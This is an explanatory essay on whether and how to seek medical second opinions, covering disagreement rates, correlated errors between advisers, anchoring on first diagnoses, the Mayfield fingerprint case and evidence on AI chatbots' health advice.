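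Reviews give ranges so wide that they are hard to use. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, published in July 2026, reports changes in diagnosis, treatment or outlook in 12% to 69% of cancer cases. Some studies count any difference, while others count only serious ones. In the Best Doctors study, second opinions changed the diagnosis for 5.1% of patients with cancer or blood disorders and the treatment for 27%. Among 591 Dutch breast cancer patients, 29% received a second opinion that differed from the first in a major way, such as on whether to have drugs before surgery.

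The top of a range can also mislead. Greenfield and colleagues write that disagreements could have had a major impact on patients in up to 58% of cases. That figure comes from a Dutch study of 188 lung cancer patients, which found 91 discrepancies, 53 of them judged potentially serious. So 58% is the share of discrepancies. As a share of cases, the figure is 28%, as reported in the 2026 review.

### Why a changed opinion is not a corrected one

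Hardeep Singh, a patient-safety researcher who worked on the Best Doctors study, told MPR News that the researchers did not know which diagnosis was right: "The first one or the second one? Or maybe both are wrong." Patients and newspapers tend to assume the second was right. In the earlier surgery example, where the surgeons were equally good, exactly half of the patients they disagreed about needed the operation.

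The second doctor may well be right more often than that. Patients commonly move from a general hospital to a cancer centre, or from a local surgeon to one who does the same operation every week. The second doctor also has the first one's test results and knows how the illness has developed since. But a patient who does better for these reasons has gained from a better adviser or later information, and might have gained as much by seeing the specialist first.

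Published rates of disagreement are higher than they would be if everybody sought a second opinion, because doubtful cases are more likely to get one. In a study of 684 men with prostate biopsies, a second look at the samples changed the diagnosis in 41.4% of cases when the urologist had requested it and in 25% when the patient had. Urologists can often tell which results look doubtful. In a French study of patients across many specialties, the odds of disagreement were nearly three times as high in complex cases. Doubt therefore seems to be a fairly good guide to when a second opinion will differ, so somebody with a routine diagnosis and a confident doctor can expect a chance of disagreement well below the published rates.

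The doctor who gives the second opinion is often also the one who judges whether the first was wrong. *Are recommended spine operations either unnecessary or too complex?* describes a spine surgeon, Gamache, who saw 155 patients for second opinions over 14 months and concluded that 69 of them had been recommended surgery they didn't need. He may well have been right, since surgeons disagree a great deal about back pain, but nobody else assessed the cases. *Second opinion in spine surgery* (Gattas, 2021) found that in half of the studies reviewed, the person who gave the second opinions had also written the paper.

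Second opinions sometimes favour surgery more than first opinions do, unlike in the spine studies. In an American study of 238 men whose prostate cancer had not spread, urologists recommended surgery in 71% of first consultations and 91% of second opinions. Second opinions also included fewer alternatives, and they recommended surgery more often even for low-risk disease. Removing the prostate is irreversible and can leave a man incontinent or impotent, while many low-risk tumours grow so slowly that doctors can monitor them instead.

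Selection may explain part of the increase, since men who want surgery have more reason to visit another urologist than men who want radiotherapy. Even so, a second opinion can push people towards the irreversible option. Urologists are surgeons, so a man who wants to hear the best case for leaving his prostate alone should probably ask a doctor who isn't a surgeon.

A few studies check the two opinions against evidence other than the second doctor's judgment. In one, 147 patients without a breast cancer diagnosis had asked specialist radiologists to reread their scans. The second reading differed from the first on 47% of the abnormalities. The first reading had missed 35% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed afterwards. A cancer diagnosis normally rests on a tissue sample, so there was evidence that the second readers were right in those cases. It doesn't show who was right about the remaining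 disagreements, some of which may have led to biopsies that found no cancer.

A third opinion is a weaker test of the second, but it is easier to get. After two biopsies found no cancer, a friend advised the actress Rita Wilson to get another pathologist's opinion. That pathologist diagnosed invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer. Before having a double mastectomy, Wilson asked a third pathologist, who agreed with the diagnosis.

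Researchers can also check both opinions against treatment guidelines. At a German university centre for breast and gynaecological cancers, 35% of the first recommendations for 164 patients did not follow the guidelines, and the second opinion improved the planned care in 57% of cases. Since 57% is more than 35%, the centre must have counted changes to some plans that already followed the guidelines, and in those cases the guidelines can't show which plan was better. Guidelines are based on the results of many earlier patients, so following them is evidence of good advice, but it doesn't show whether these 164 women lived longer.

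To test whether second opinions leave patients better off, researchers could offer one to a random half of a large group of patients and compare the two halves a few years later. None of the 33 studies in Greenfield and colleagues' review had any control group. None examined unintended consequences, and only 11 adjusted for other differences between patients. People who get second opinions are on average richer and better educated, and such people tend to live longer anyway, so a simple comparison of survival would overstate the benefit of second opinions.

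### Delay, money and worry

At Utrecht, a median of 97 days passed between a patient's last appointment with the earlier doctor and the first with the new one. Those who received a diagnosis then waited a median of another 64 days for it. The delay may not matter much for somebody who has been tired for three years, but it could for somebody with cancer, depending on how long it is.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of patients with a certain cancer die of it if they are treated promptly, and that each month of waiting adds 0.7 percentage points. If 1,000 patients wait a month for a second opinion, seven more of them die. If the second opinions change the treatment of 300, the new treatments have to save seven lives in that group to make up for the delay, so the group's risk of death must fall from 10.7% to about 8.4%. After a three-month wait, it would have to fall from 12.1% to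 5.1%, which is a large reduction to expect from a change of treatment. A one-week wait would cause fewer than two extra deaths, and even modest improvements in treatment would outweigh that.

Much of the delay is avoidable. If the first surgeon's earliest date is six weeks away, a patient who books it and sees another surgeon in the second week loses no time unless she changes her mind. The delay is dangerous when a patient gives up her date and only then starts looking for another surgeon.

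The price of a second opinion varies with the country and the insurer. *Who gets second opinions?* estimates that 19% of Americans who had visited a doctor in the previous year got a second opinion, at a total cost of $3.2 billion in 1994. In 2015 the Cleveland Clinic charged $565 for an online second opinion, or $745 with a review of tissue samples, and did not accept insurance for it. Repeated tests add to the bill. At Utrecht, 89% of the patients who had routine blood tests had already had them elsewhere, and between 23% and 33% of X-rays, ultrasounds and CT scans were repeats. Some of the repeats were useful, since a repeated CT scan produced relevant information about as often as a new one.

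Greenfield and colleagues looked for cost-effectiveness studies of patient-initiated second opinions and found none. Preventing one needless operation could save enough to pay for dozens of consultations, but a second opinion can also lead to more expensive treatment. At Mayo, patients whose diagnosis changed completely had significantly higher diagnostic costs than the rest, though the money was probably well spent if the new diagnosis was right.

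Most patients say they are glad they sought a second opinion. In the German and Australian cancer studies, between 79% and 94% called it helpful and reassuring. In a study of 70 Dutch cancer patients, two-thirds of those with advanced disease had hoped for or expected a different opinion, but most found that the second largely or completely matched the first. They became less uncertain but stayed just as anxious. Patients at a neurology clinic rated their second consultation more highly than their first, but two years later their satisfaction had fallen back to its earlier level.

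### Who gets a second opinion

In most studies, people who get second opinions have more education and money than those who don't, and they tend to live near large hospitals. Uninsured cancer patients in Australia and the United States were much less likely to get one. Among American women with an early, non-invasive form of breast cancer, Spanish-speaking Latinas got fewer second opinions than white women or English-speaking Latinas. A few studies, however, found no difference by race.

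*Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* cites a breast cancer study in which women with low incomes, and African American and Latin American women, waited longer than other women for treatment after a second opinion. If a two-week delay does little harm and a three-month delay does a lot, the same advice to get a second opinion may be good for one woman and bad for another with the same tumour, because the second has to wait longer for an appointment.

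In Japan, 79% of general hospital patients said they would want a second opinion on a cancer diagnosis, but only 1.6% of more than 2.6 million cancer patients got one. Fees and reluctance to question a doctor may both be part of the reason. Making the consultation free does not solve the problem by itself. Germany's statutory right abolished the fee for certain operations, but most of the patients May and colleagues surveyed had not learned where to find an authorised doctor. The survey was too small to show whether the right has prevented operations or improved anyone's health.

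### How the first adviser responds

A second opinion can also change the first one. A surgeon who expects a review may become more careful, which is called the sentinel effect. However, experiments in *Conflicted advice and second opinions* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2015) suggest that the prospect of a second opinion can make the first one worse. University alumni advised other participants online about the number of filled dots in a grid of 900. The advisers knew the answer was 301. The people they advised saw only nine of the dots and earned a $5 voucher for a guess within ten of the right number. The advisers earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was too high by at least 100, so they had a reason to lie.

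Some advisers knew that their partner would also hear from a second adviser, who had no incentive to exaggerate but had to estimate the number of dots from the full grid. Of these first advisers, 78.7% exaggerated by ten dots or more, compared with 50.5% of those who did not know of a second adviser or did not have one. They were also more willing to admit wanting to maximise their own payment. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people feel less responsible for someone who can get help elsewhere, and may see the second opinion as a sign of distrust that excuses them from being generous.

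In a second experiment, participants could buy a second opinion for $2. Just knowing that participants had this option made the first advisers exaggerate more.

The people who received advice were still better off with two advisers. In the first experiment, 48% of those with two advisers guessed correctly, against 29% of those who heard only from the adviser with the conflict of interest. The success rate with two advisers was about the same whether or not the first adviser knew about the second. So the extra dishonesty did not cancel the benefit, at least when people knew how each adviser was paid. Someone who learns that a second opinion is available but doesn't get one may be worse off than if none were available, because the adviser has become less careful and nobody corrects the advice.

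Unlike alumni playing for vouchers, doctors rarely conceal an answer they know to be right, and most of their bias is probably unconscious. They also see their patients again. In two further experiments, Sah and Loewenstein found that first advisers exaggerated less when the second adviser was well informed and cheap to consult, and when bad advice might lose them future business. First advisers exaggerated more when they knew the second opinion would be poor.

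This may be why surgeons in Massachusetts responded to review by recommending fewer operations. Every patient had to see the second surgeon, who was qualified to judge the case, and the first surgeon would face the same review with the next patient. A patient arranging her own second opinion can't reproduce all these conditions, but she can tell her surgeon that she has an appointment with a named specialist next week. The experimental results suggest that this would make him more careful than hearing that she might seek another opinion.

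## Whether the second adviser judges independently of the first

The earlier calculations assumed that the two surgeons' errors are independent, meaning that when one surgeon is wrong, the other is no more likely to be wrong. This is rarely true of real advisers. If the second surgeon tends to go wrong on the same patients as the first, he will confirm many of the first one's mistakes, and those patients will go into their operations more confident than before.

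### Two advisers who are each wrong one time in ten

Suppose two advisers answer the same yes-or-no question and each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases, both are right in 81%, and they disagree in the other 18%. So when they agree, they are right 98.8% of the time (81/82).

The error correlation, *r*, measures how far two advisers go wrong on the same cases. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they make exactly the same mistakes. When both have the same error rate *p*, the chance that both are wrong is:

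P(both wrong) = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two advisers each have an error rate of 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5% of cases, both are right in 85.5%, and they disagree in 9%. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | They disagree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 98.8% |
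| 0.2 | 2.8% | 14.4% | 96.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 94.0% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 3.6% | 91.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Advisers with correlated errors agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Out of 100 mistakes by the first adviser, an independent second adviser would contradict 90, and one with a correlation of 0.5 would contradict 45. In the original surgery example, an independent second opinion was worth 5.1 units. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of disagreements and so reduces that value to about 2.6, and a correlation of 1 reduces it to zero, however skilled the second surgeon is.

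Even a small correlation matters when errors are rare. If each of two advisers is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in one case in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 raises that to about 11 in 10,000. People who rely on a double-check to make a disaster almost impossible can therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

### How much several opinions are worth

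A standard formula in statistics converts a number of correlated opinions into the number of independent ones that would be equally useful. For *n* advisers, it is:

Effective number of opinions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Two advisers with a correlation (*r*) of 0.5 count as 1.33 independent ones, and five count as 1.67. Adding more advisers can never bring the total above 1/*r*, which here is 2.

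Averaging estimates reduces error less when the errors are related. Suppose several estate agents value a house, and each is typically wrong by £20,000. If their errors were independent, the average of three valuations would typically be wrong by about £11,500. But agents look at the same recent sales nearby, so their errors are likely to be related. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of three is typically wrong by about £16,300, and the average of nine by about £14,900. Nine such valuations are therefore slightly less accurate on average than the average of two independent ones.

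The formula is exact only if the advisers are equally accurate, every pair has the same correlation, and the person takes a plain average. It is a rough guide for votes on a yes-or-no question. It also leaves out any bias that all the advisers share. If every agent adds £10,000 to the valuation to win the seller's business, the average will be £10,000 too high however many agents the seller asks. People seldom know *r*, so the formula is most useful as a warning that a fifth similar adviser adds very little.

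### Hard cases

Advisers who have never met can still make the same mistakes. Engineers once hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write several versions of a program, assuming the versions would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 by running 27 separately written programs through a million tests each. The programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent (recounted in Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Eckhardt and Lee had explained the year before that this should happen because some inputs are harder than others, and even differently designed programs tend to fail on the hard ones.

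The same can happen with two doctors. Suppose that 90% of cases are easy and each doctor gets 5% of them wrong, while 10% are hard and each gets 55% of them wrong. Each doctor is then wrong 10% of the time overall, as in the first example. Even if neither knows anything about the other's answer, both are wrong in 3.25% of cases instead of 1%, and nearly all of those cases are hard ones. The error correlation of 0.25 comes entirely from some cases being harder than others, so keeping the doctors apart would not reduce it.

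Pathologists' readings of breast biopsies show a similar pattern. In *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016) used readings by 115 American pathologists. Each had examined 60 slides from a set of 240 without seeing anyone else's diagnosis. They chose among four diagnoses: benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (an early cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue) and invasive cancer. Three experienced pathologists had agreed on a reference diagnosis for each slide. The researchers simulated second opinions by pairing the readings. If two pathologists disagreed, the researchers used a third reading to decide between them, and if all three differed, they took the middle diagnosis.

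A single pathologist differed from the reference diagnosis in 24.7% of readings. When every slide got a second opinion, with a third where needed, the figure fell to 18.1%. However, the pathologists' errors were not independent. Two pathologists agreed on about 70% of slides on average, but would have agreed on at most 63% if their errors had been independent. For agreement to be that high, both must have been wrong in at least 10% of cases, compared with the 6% expected from independent errors. That implies an error correlation of at least 0.2, even though none of them had seen another's answer.

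Error rates were highest for atypia. Single readings of it were wrong 52% of the time, and the rate stayed above 34% under all 12 strategies that Elmore and colleagues tried. Single readings of invasive cancer were wrong only 4% of the time. About two-thirds of American pathology laboratories have rules on second opinions, and most of these rules require one for a new diagnosis of invasive cancer. When the researchers limited second opinions to slides that the first pathologist had called invasive cancer, the overall error rate fell only from 24.7% to 23.9%, a change that could be due to chance. This check will catch few mistakes, but a laboratory may still want it because the treatment is so drastic.

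Second readings did more for people whose tissue was benign. On first reading, pathologists gave 12.9% of benign slides too serious a diagnosis. This fell to 6.0% when every slide that the first pathologist had called atypia or worse got a second opinion. A woman considering surgery because of a diagnosis of atypia or worse could therefore have good reason to ask for another reading. A second reading helped on average even when the first pathologist hadn't wanted one.

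The second reader's skill mattered too. Pathologists who saw at least ten breast biopsies a week were wrong in 21.5% of single readings, compared with 26.4% for the others. When the busier pathologists gave every opinion, the error rate fell to 14.3%, the lowest in the study. The test set had a higher proportion of difficult slides than ordinary practice, so the average patient's risk of a wrong diagnosis is lower than any of these figures. The study counted a reading as wrong if it disagreed with an expert panel, which could also be wrong. Elmore and colleagues did not study whether patients fared better.

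### The same records and the same training

Every pathologist in that study looked at the same slide for a given patient. If the needle had missed the tumour, or someone had put the wrong name on the slide, a careful second reading would have repeated the error. Suppose two in every hundred records contain a mistake that no reader could notice. Even if a hundred excellent doctors read those two records, all of them would be wrong. Those patients would learn more from a new biopsy than from another opinion on the old one.

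The patient can also be a shared source. If she forgets to tell the first surgeon about a medicine she takes, she will probably forget to tell the second, especially if she has got used to telling her story a certain way.

Doctors who trained together, or who belong to the same specialty, also tend to share assumptions about which treatments work. Mixing specialties can reduce this problem, as in the earlier example of an orthopaedic surgeon and a physiatrist (a doctor of physical medicine) assessing proposed spinal operations. In *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, a study of such a pair at the Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein, a review panel made the final recommendation if both doctors favoured surgery or they couldn't agree. The arrangement required an extra review before surgery but not before physiotherapy, which a patient can stop at any time.

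An adviser from a different specialty also has assumptions. A physiatrist may be too hopeful about exercise, as a surgeon may be about surgery. But the two are less likely to be wrong about the same patient for the same reason, and a patient who hears both can ask each to respond to the other's advice.

### Knowing the first answer

Doctors who give second opinions usually know what the first doctor concluded, which can make the two opinions more alike. Elmore later led a randomised trial of this effect, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022). In it, 149 dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease under the microscope, each interpreted 18 skin biopsies that ranged from benign to invasive melanoma. At least a year later they got the same slides again, without knowing they were the same. For a random selection of the slides, they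 also saw another specialist's real diagnosis, which was always either more severe or less severe than their own first diagnosis.

When dermatopathologists rereading slides saw another diagnosis that was more severe than their own first one, they were 52% more likely to give a more severe diagnosis than when they saw no other diagnosis. When the other diagnosis was less severe, they were 38% more likely to give a milder one. The results were similar for those who had said earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. Some dermatopathologists changed a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one. Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) quotes the researchers' recommendation that second readers not see the first opinion if the aim is an independent diagnosis. Most dermatopathologists, however, prefer to see it.

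Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, suggested that the effects were large because these biopsies are so hard to diagnose. She added that hard cases are also where second opinions matter most (University of Washington Department of Biostatistics, *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis*).

A doctor can reasonably move towards a colleague's diagnosis. The colleague may well be right, and conciliationists would say that some movement is the proper response to disagreement. But the patient then counts the first opinion twice, because she hears it from the first doctor and again as part of the second doctor's answer, and takes the match as confirmation.

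Knowing the first opinion affects some doctors more than others. In *Do First Opinions Affect Second Opinions?*, Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues (2012) gave 332 Israeli doctors eight imaginary cases and told half of them what another doctor had advised. Orthopaedic surgeons who knew that a colleague had suggested an intervention had about 44% higher odds of choosing a more interventionist treatment, and the effect was clear in four of the eight cases. Neurologists showed no significant effect. Years of experience made no difference in either specialty. The doctors were answering a questionnaire and were not a random sample, but the results suggest that a patient should be more careful about revealing the first opinion to a second surgeon when the first has recommended an operation.

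Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription and compares it with the first nurse's. If the first nurse instead states the dose and holds up the syringe, the second may agree without working it out, and both can miss a mistake in the calculation.

### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004 bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators, and the FBI Laboratory identified it as belonging to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, the head of the unit also examined it, and an expert chosen by Mayfield's lawyers agreed with them. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May. About two weeks later Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud.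 According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), Mayfield spent 14 days in custody, and the FBI apologised to him.

Four experienced examiners had therefore made the same mistake, and it contributed that their judgments were not independent in several ways. The Justice Department's *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* reports that an international panel of fingerprint experts concluded that knowing the first examiner's result had "tainted" the two later FBI examinations. The panel recommended verification by examiners who don't know the earlier result.

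But the case was also unusually hard. The first examiner had marked 15 points at which the print from the bag seemed to match Mayfield's, and ten of them were later used to identify Daoud. Mayfield's print had come from a computer search of a database covering more than 47 million people. Such a search returns the closest prints in the database, so if the right person isn't in it, the examiner gets the strangers' prints that are easiest to mistake for his. One panel member told the Inspector General's office that he had come across 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one had started with a computer search.

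The expert on Mayfield's side, Kenneth Moses, later said he had never seen or read of two different people's prints sharing eight such details. A blind examiner might have reasoned the same way and been just as wrong.

The other five points are better evidence for blind checking. They matched nothing on Daoud's finger, and the Inspector General's office and its consultants found little or no support for them when they looked at the print from the bag alone. The examiners had seen the features in Mayfield's clear print and then read them into the blurred one. An examiner who had to mark up the blurred print first would have been less likely to find them. The FBI Laboratory now requires its examiners to finish and record their analysis of a crime-scene print before they look at any suspect's prints.

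The mistake came to light because the Spanish police found a third print that was a better match. The three later examiners could not have found it by rechecking, because they were all judging the same pair of prints.

### Loyalty to colleagues

A second doctor may reach an independent judgement and still not tell the patient all of it. Hillen, Woei-A-Jin and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of Challenges Encountered by Dutch Oncologists*, interviewed 26 cancer and blood specialists who had given second opinions and whose own patients had asked for them. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* reports that specialists in these interviews avoided reporting minor discrepancies to protect their relationships with the referring doctors. They could also feel constrained when they agreed with the first doctor, because saying so might take away the patient's hope.

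Jarach reports in *Second opinions offend oncologists in two ways* that some referring doctors felt hurt when a patient they had worked hard to treat went elsewhere for a second opinion, or when a patient arranged the visit without telling them. One told patients he was willing to arrange a second opinion but that it had "zero-point-zero value". Others offered one before the patient asked, and many thought their relationship with a patient had grown stronger when the patient came back.

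These interviews show why a doctor might stay quiet, but not how often it happens. The doctors were talking about minor differences, and nothing they said suggests that they would conceal a wrong diagnosis. *Communication about Prognosis during Patient-Initiated Second Opinion Consultations in Advanced Cancer Care* examined actual consultations and found that consulting oncologists often supported what the first doctor had said about the patient's outlook. It is unclear whether they were protecting a colleague or simply agreed.

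Even so, a difference that seems minor to a doctor may matter to the patient. If the second oncologist thinks the operation is reasonable but would have tried drugs for two months first, he might not mention this, even though a patient who was dreading the operation would want to know.

### Should the second adviser see the first report?

A good argument for showing the second adviser the first report is that he can find errors in its reasoning. He may notice, for example, that the first surgeon ruled out a treatment because of an allergy the patient doesn't have. An adviser who hasn't seen the report might reach the right answer without discovering why the first surgeon didn't, and the patient would be left with two conflicting recommendations. Vashitz and colleagues found that first opinions can sway surgeons, but they accept that weighing those opinions may lead to a better informed decision.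 *Analysis of motives and patient satisfaction in oncological second opinions* advises the second doctor to contact the first when information is missing or a recommendation is hard to understand.

Whether the second adviser should see the first adviser's report depends on what the patient can do about a disagreement. Suppose the first adviser is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. A blind second adviser, who hasn't seen the report and so has less information, is wrong 15% of the time, independently of the first. She catches 85 of the 100 mistakes but also objects to 135 right answers. An informed second adviser is influenced by the report but also learns from it. He catches 50 of the mistakes and objects to 30 right answers, so he is wrong in 8% of cases.

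If patients have to act on the second answer straight away, the informed adviser is the better choice, being more accurate. If they can settle a disagreement with another test or a third opinion, the blind adviser may be better, because only 15 of the 100 mistakes go unnoticed, compared with 50 with the informed adviser. But patients then have to sort out 220 disagreements instead of 80. That extra work will often be worthwhile before an irreversible operation if there is time for it.

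The second adviser can usually judge independently and still use the first report. He first studies the scans and the history and commits to a recommendation. Then he reads the first report and says whether it changes his mind and why. If it does, the patient knows that he started from a different view, which she would not have learned if he had read the report first. This takes longer than a single reading, and it works only if he commits to his recommendation before seeing the report.

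### What a patient can do

The simplest step is to hold back the first adviser's conclusion. A patient can say that another doctor has made a recommendation and that she will describe it after hearing this doctor's view. The second doctor still needs the scans, test results, list of medicines and treatment history, and is likely to give worse advice without them. Separating these findings from the first doctor's plan takes some preparation, because referral letters often mix the two. Asking "What would you do about this?" also gives less away than asking "Do I really need the amputation?"

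For scans and biopsies, the patient can ask for a blind reading, in which the second reader doesn't see the first result. In an earlier survey that Elmore and colleagues cite, about half of the pathologists said they typically did not tell a second reviewer their own diagnosis, so the request would not seem strange to many of them. If the laboratory can't arrange a blind reading, the patient can at least ask whether the second reader saw the first result.

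She can also go to another institution, because a doctor at the same hospital may have the same habits, depend on the same laboratory, and have to keep working with the first surgeon. Asking the first surgeon to suggest a colleague is convenient, but he may choose someone who thinks as he does. If she is deciding whether to have surgery at all, a doctor in a different specialty may help more than one at a different hospital. If she is deciding which operation to have, she probably needs another surgeon, and experience with the condition should count for more than independence from the first surgeon.

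Sometimes an independent adviser doesn't exist. There may be only a few specialists in a rare tumour, all of whom trained together and meet at the same conferences. Their opinions are still the best available, but agreement among three of them is only somewhat stronger evidence than one opinion, and much weaker than agreement among three independent specialists. If the patient is still in doubt, she may learn more from a repeat biopsy or a different kind of scan than from a fourth specialist.

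## Whether advice from an AI system needs a second opinion

A patient who can't find an independent specialist can still ask a chatbot. In January 2026 more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about their health, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). People who have already seen a doctor get a second opinion from the chatbot, but others get their first and have to decide whether to act on it or ask a person as well.

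A chatbot's advice to amputate a leg gets a second opinion anyway, because a surgeon has to examine the leg and agree to operate. Whether to seek a second opinion matters more for irreversible steps that people can take alone, such as resigning, deleting files, or stopping the tablets that protect a transplanted kidney. Staying at home with a headache can also cause irreversible harm if the headache comes from bleeding in the brain.

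### Should a qualified person always confirm it?

Rebecca Payne, a British general practitioner, comes close to saying that a qualified person should confirm any AI advice before an irreversible step. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), she says that AI isn't ready to take on the role of the physician and that asking a language model about symptoms can be dangerous.

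The first argument for such a rule is that some answers are bad and patients can't reliably tell which. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians graded 888 answers that four chatbots gave to patients' questions. They judged 5% of the answers from the safest chatbot unsafe, and 13% of those from the two worst. These were older models, but with millions of people asking every day, even a much lower rate would affect many of them. A widely used model may also repeat the same mistake about a drug to everyone who asks, whereas one doctor's mistake harms only his own patients.

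A rule of always confirming the advice catches even errors that no one suspects, as does the surgeon's rule of always reading her notes. Before an irreversible step, an appointment is usually a small burden compared with what the patient could lose.

### The same standards as for any other expert

Another answer is that people should check advice from an AI system exactly as they would check advice from a person, because the value of information is calculated the same way for both. They should ask how often the adviser is right about this kind of question, whether it is biased, and whether another opinion could change the decision. If a model were right 95% of the time and a tired junior doctor 80%, a rule that required confirmation only for the model would leave the less reliable advice unchecked.

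Adam Mahdi of the Oxford Internet Institute argues that AI systems need testing with real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials. Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, says in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that independent evaluation should be routine. Neither suggests that patients could skip seeing a doctor if a system performed well.

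Holding an AI system to the same standards as a human expert can also mean checking its advice more. Patients know that a surgeon has passed examinations and trained under supervision, and that he answers to a regulator. If they know nothing comparable about a chatbot, they have less reason to trust its advice.

### When insisting on confirmation does harm

The remaining answer is that insisting on a second opinion can hurt people when the AI system is as good as the available human, or when no human is available. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, supplies much of the argument. In KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, he encourages patients to use these tools because care is hard to get and afford, and calls their advice "substantially better than nothing". Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai, whose study found serious faults in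 one such tool, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the need for them is real. Neither man wants AI to replace doctors, so this answer goes further than either of them does.

Suppose a future system is right 95% of the time about whether patients need an urgent operation, while the only surgeon within reach is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Of 100 patients who need the operation, the system recommends it to 95. If the surgeon must confirm each recommendation, 76 get it. Of 100 patients who don't need it, the system wrongly recommends it to five, and the surgeon prevents four of those operations. Using the harm values from the earlier surgery example, the 19 extra missed operations cause 1,140 units of harm, while the four avoided operations prevent only 400.

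The harm here comes from giving the less accurate adviser a veto. If the patients could weigh the surgeon's objection themselves, they would work out that 19 of the 23 people in their position need the operation, and go ahead. Asking him would then only delay the operation, but some patients don't have time to wait. A man who lives four hours from a hospital and has the signs of a stroke shouldn't wait for a doctor to call back before he calls an ambulance.

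How far this argument applies today depends on how good the advice is when ordinary people ask for it.

### What happened when the public used chatbots

The best evidence is a randomised trial. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom short descriptions of a patient at home. The trial used ten cases, ranging from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage. Participants had to choose among five next steps, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought the patient might have. Some used one of three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

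Given the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition only about a third of the time and chose the right next step about 43% of the time. The control group did equally well on the next step and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Much of the models' knowledge did not reach users. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of conversations, because users often left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user added more symptoms later. Users then had to choose among the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.2 conditions per conversation. Only 34% of these were correct, and the users' final lists were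 hardly better, at 39%.

Small differences in wording could greatly change the model's advice. Newsmax's *Study* (2026) recounts how two participants described the same brain haemorrhage. One wrote of the "worst headache ever", and the model told him to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the model advised lying down in a darkened room. A doctor would probably have asked both how suddenly the headache had started.

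The trial doesn't refute Wachter, because its control group had the internet and a good public health website, as many people do, rather than no help at all. Participants also had to imagine their symptoms, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or question the chatbot more persistently.

The models were old by the time the journal published the trial in February 2026, because the participants had used them between August and October 2024. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, an OpenAI spokesperson cited internal data and said that the company had since phased out the model in the trial and that current ones were significantly better at health questions. This is plausible, but the tested models could already name the condition almost every time, so more medical knowledge would help only if a model also asked better questions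 or explained its answer more clearly. Bean and colleagues found that neither scores on medical exam questions nor simulations in which another model played the patient predicted how well people did with a model. The simulated patients chose the right next step 57% of the time, much more often than the real participants did.

Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with models from 2026 yet, although the Oxford team plans a similar study in other countries and languages. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a newer trial of an easier task, preparing people for a doctor's appointment. The trial was offered to 5,960 American adults and compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of a system designed for the task. People who used the specialized system were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. They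 rated themselves right after the conversation, so the results don't show that anyone made a better decision, but they were going to see a doctor anyway. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who studies AI at Harvard, recommends using a language model just before or after seeing a doctor and discourages people from relying on one in an emergency.

### Emergencies rated too mild

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases and had the chatbot assign each one of four levels of urgency. They collected 960 answers by varying details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms. The chatbot rated 52% of the emergencies too mild, usually recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours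 instead of an immediate trip to an emergency department.

The 52% that newspapers repeated rests on few cases. It represents 33 of 64 answers, all about either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. In another 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies, the chatbot never rated the emergency too mild. Ramaswamy and colleagues think it recognises emergencies with classic symptoms but has trouble when the danger depends on how the illness is developing. In one asthma case, it pointed out an early sign that breathing was failing and then explained it away.

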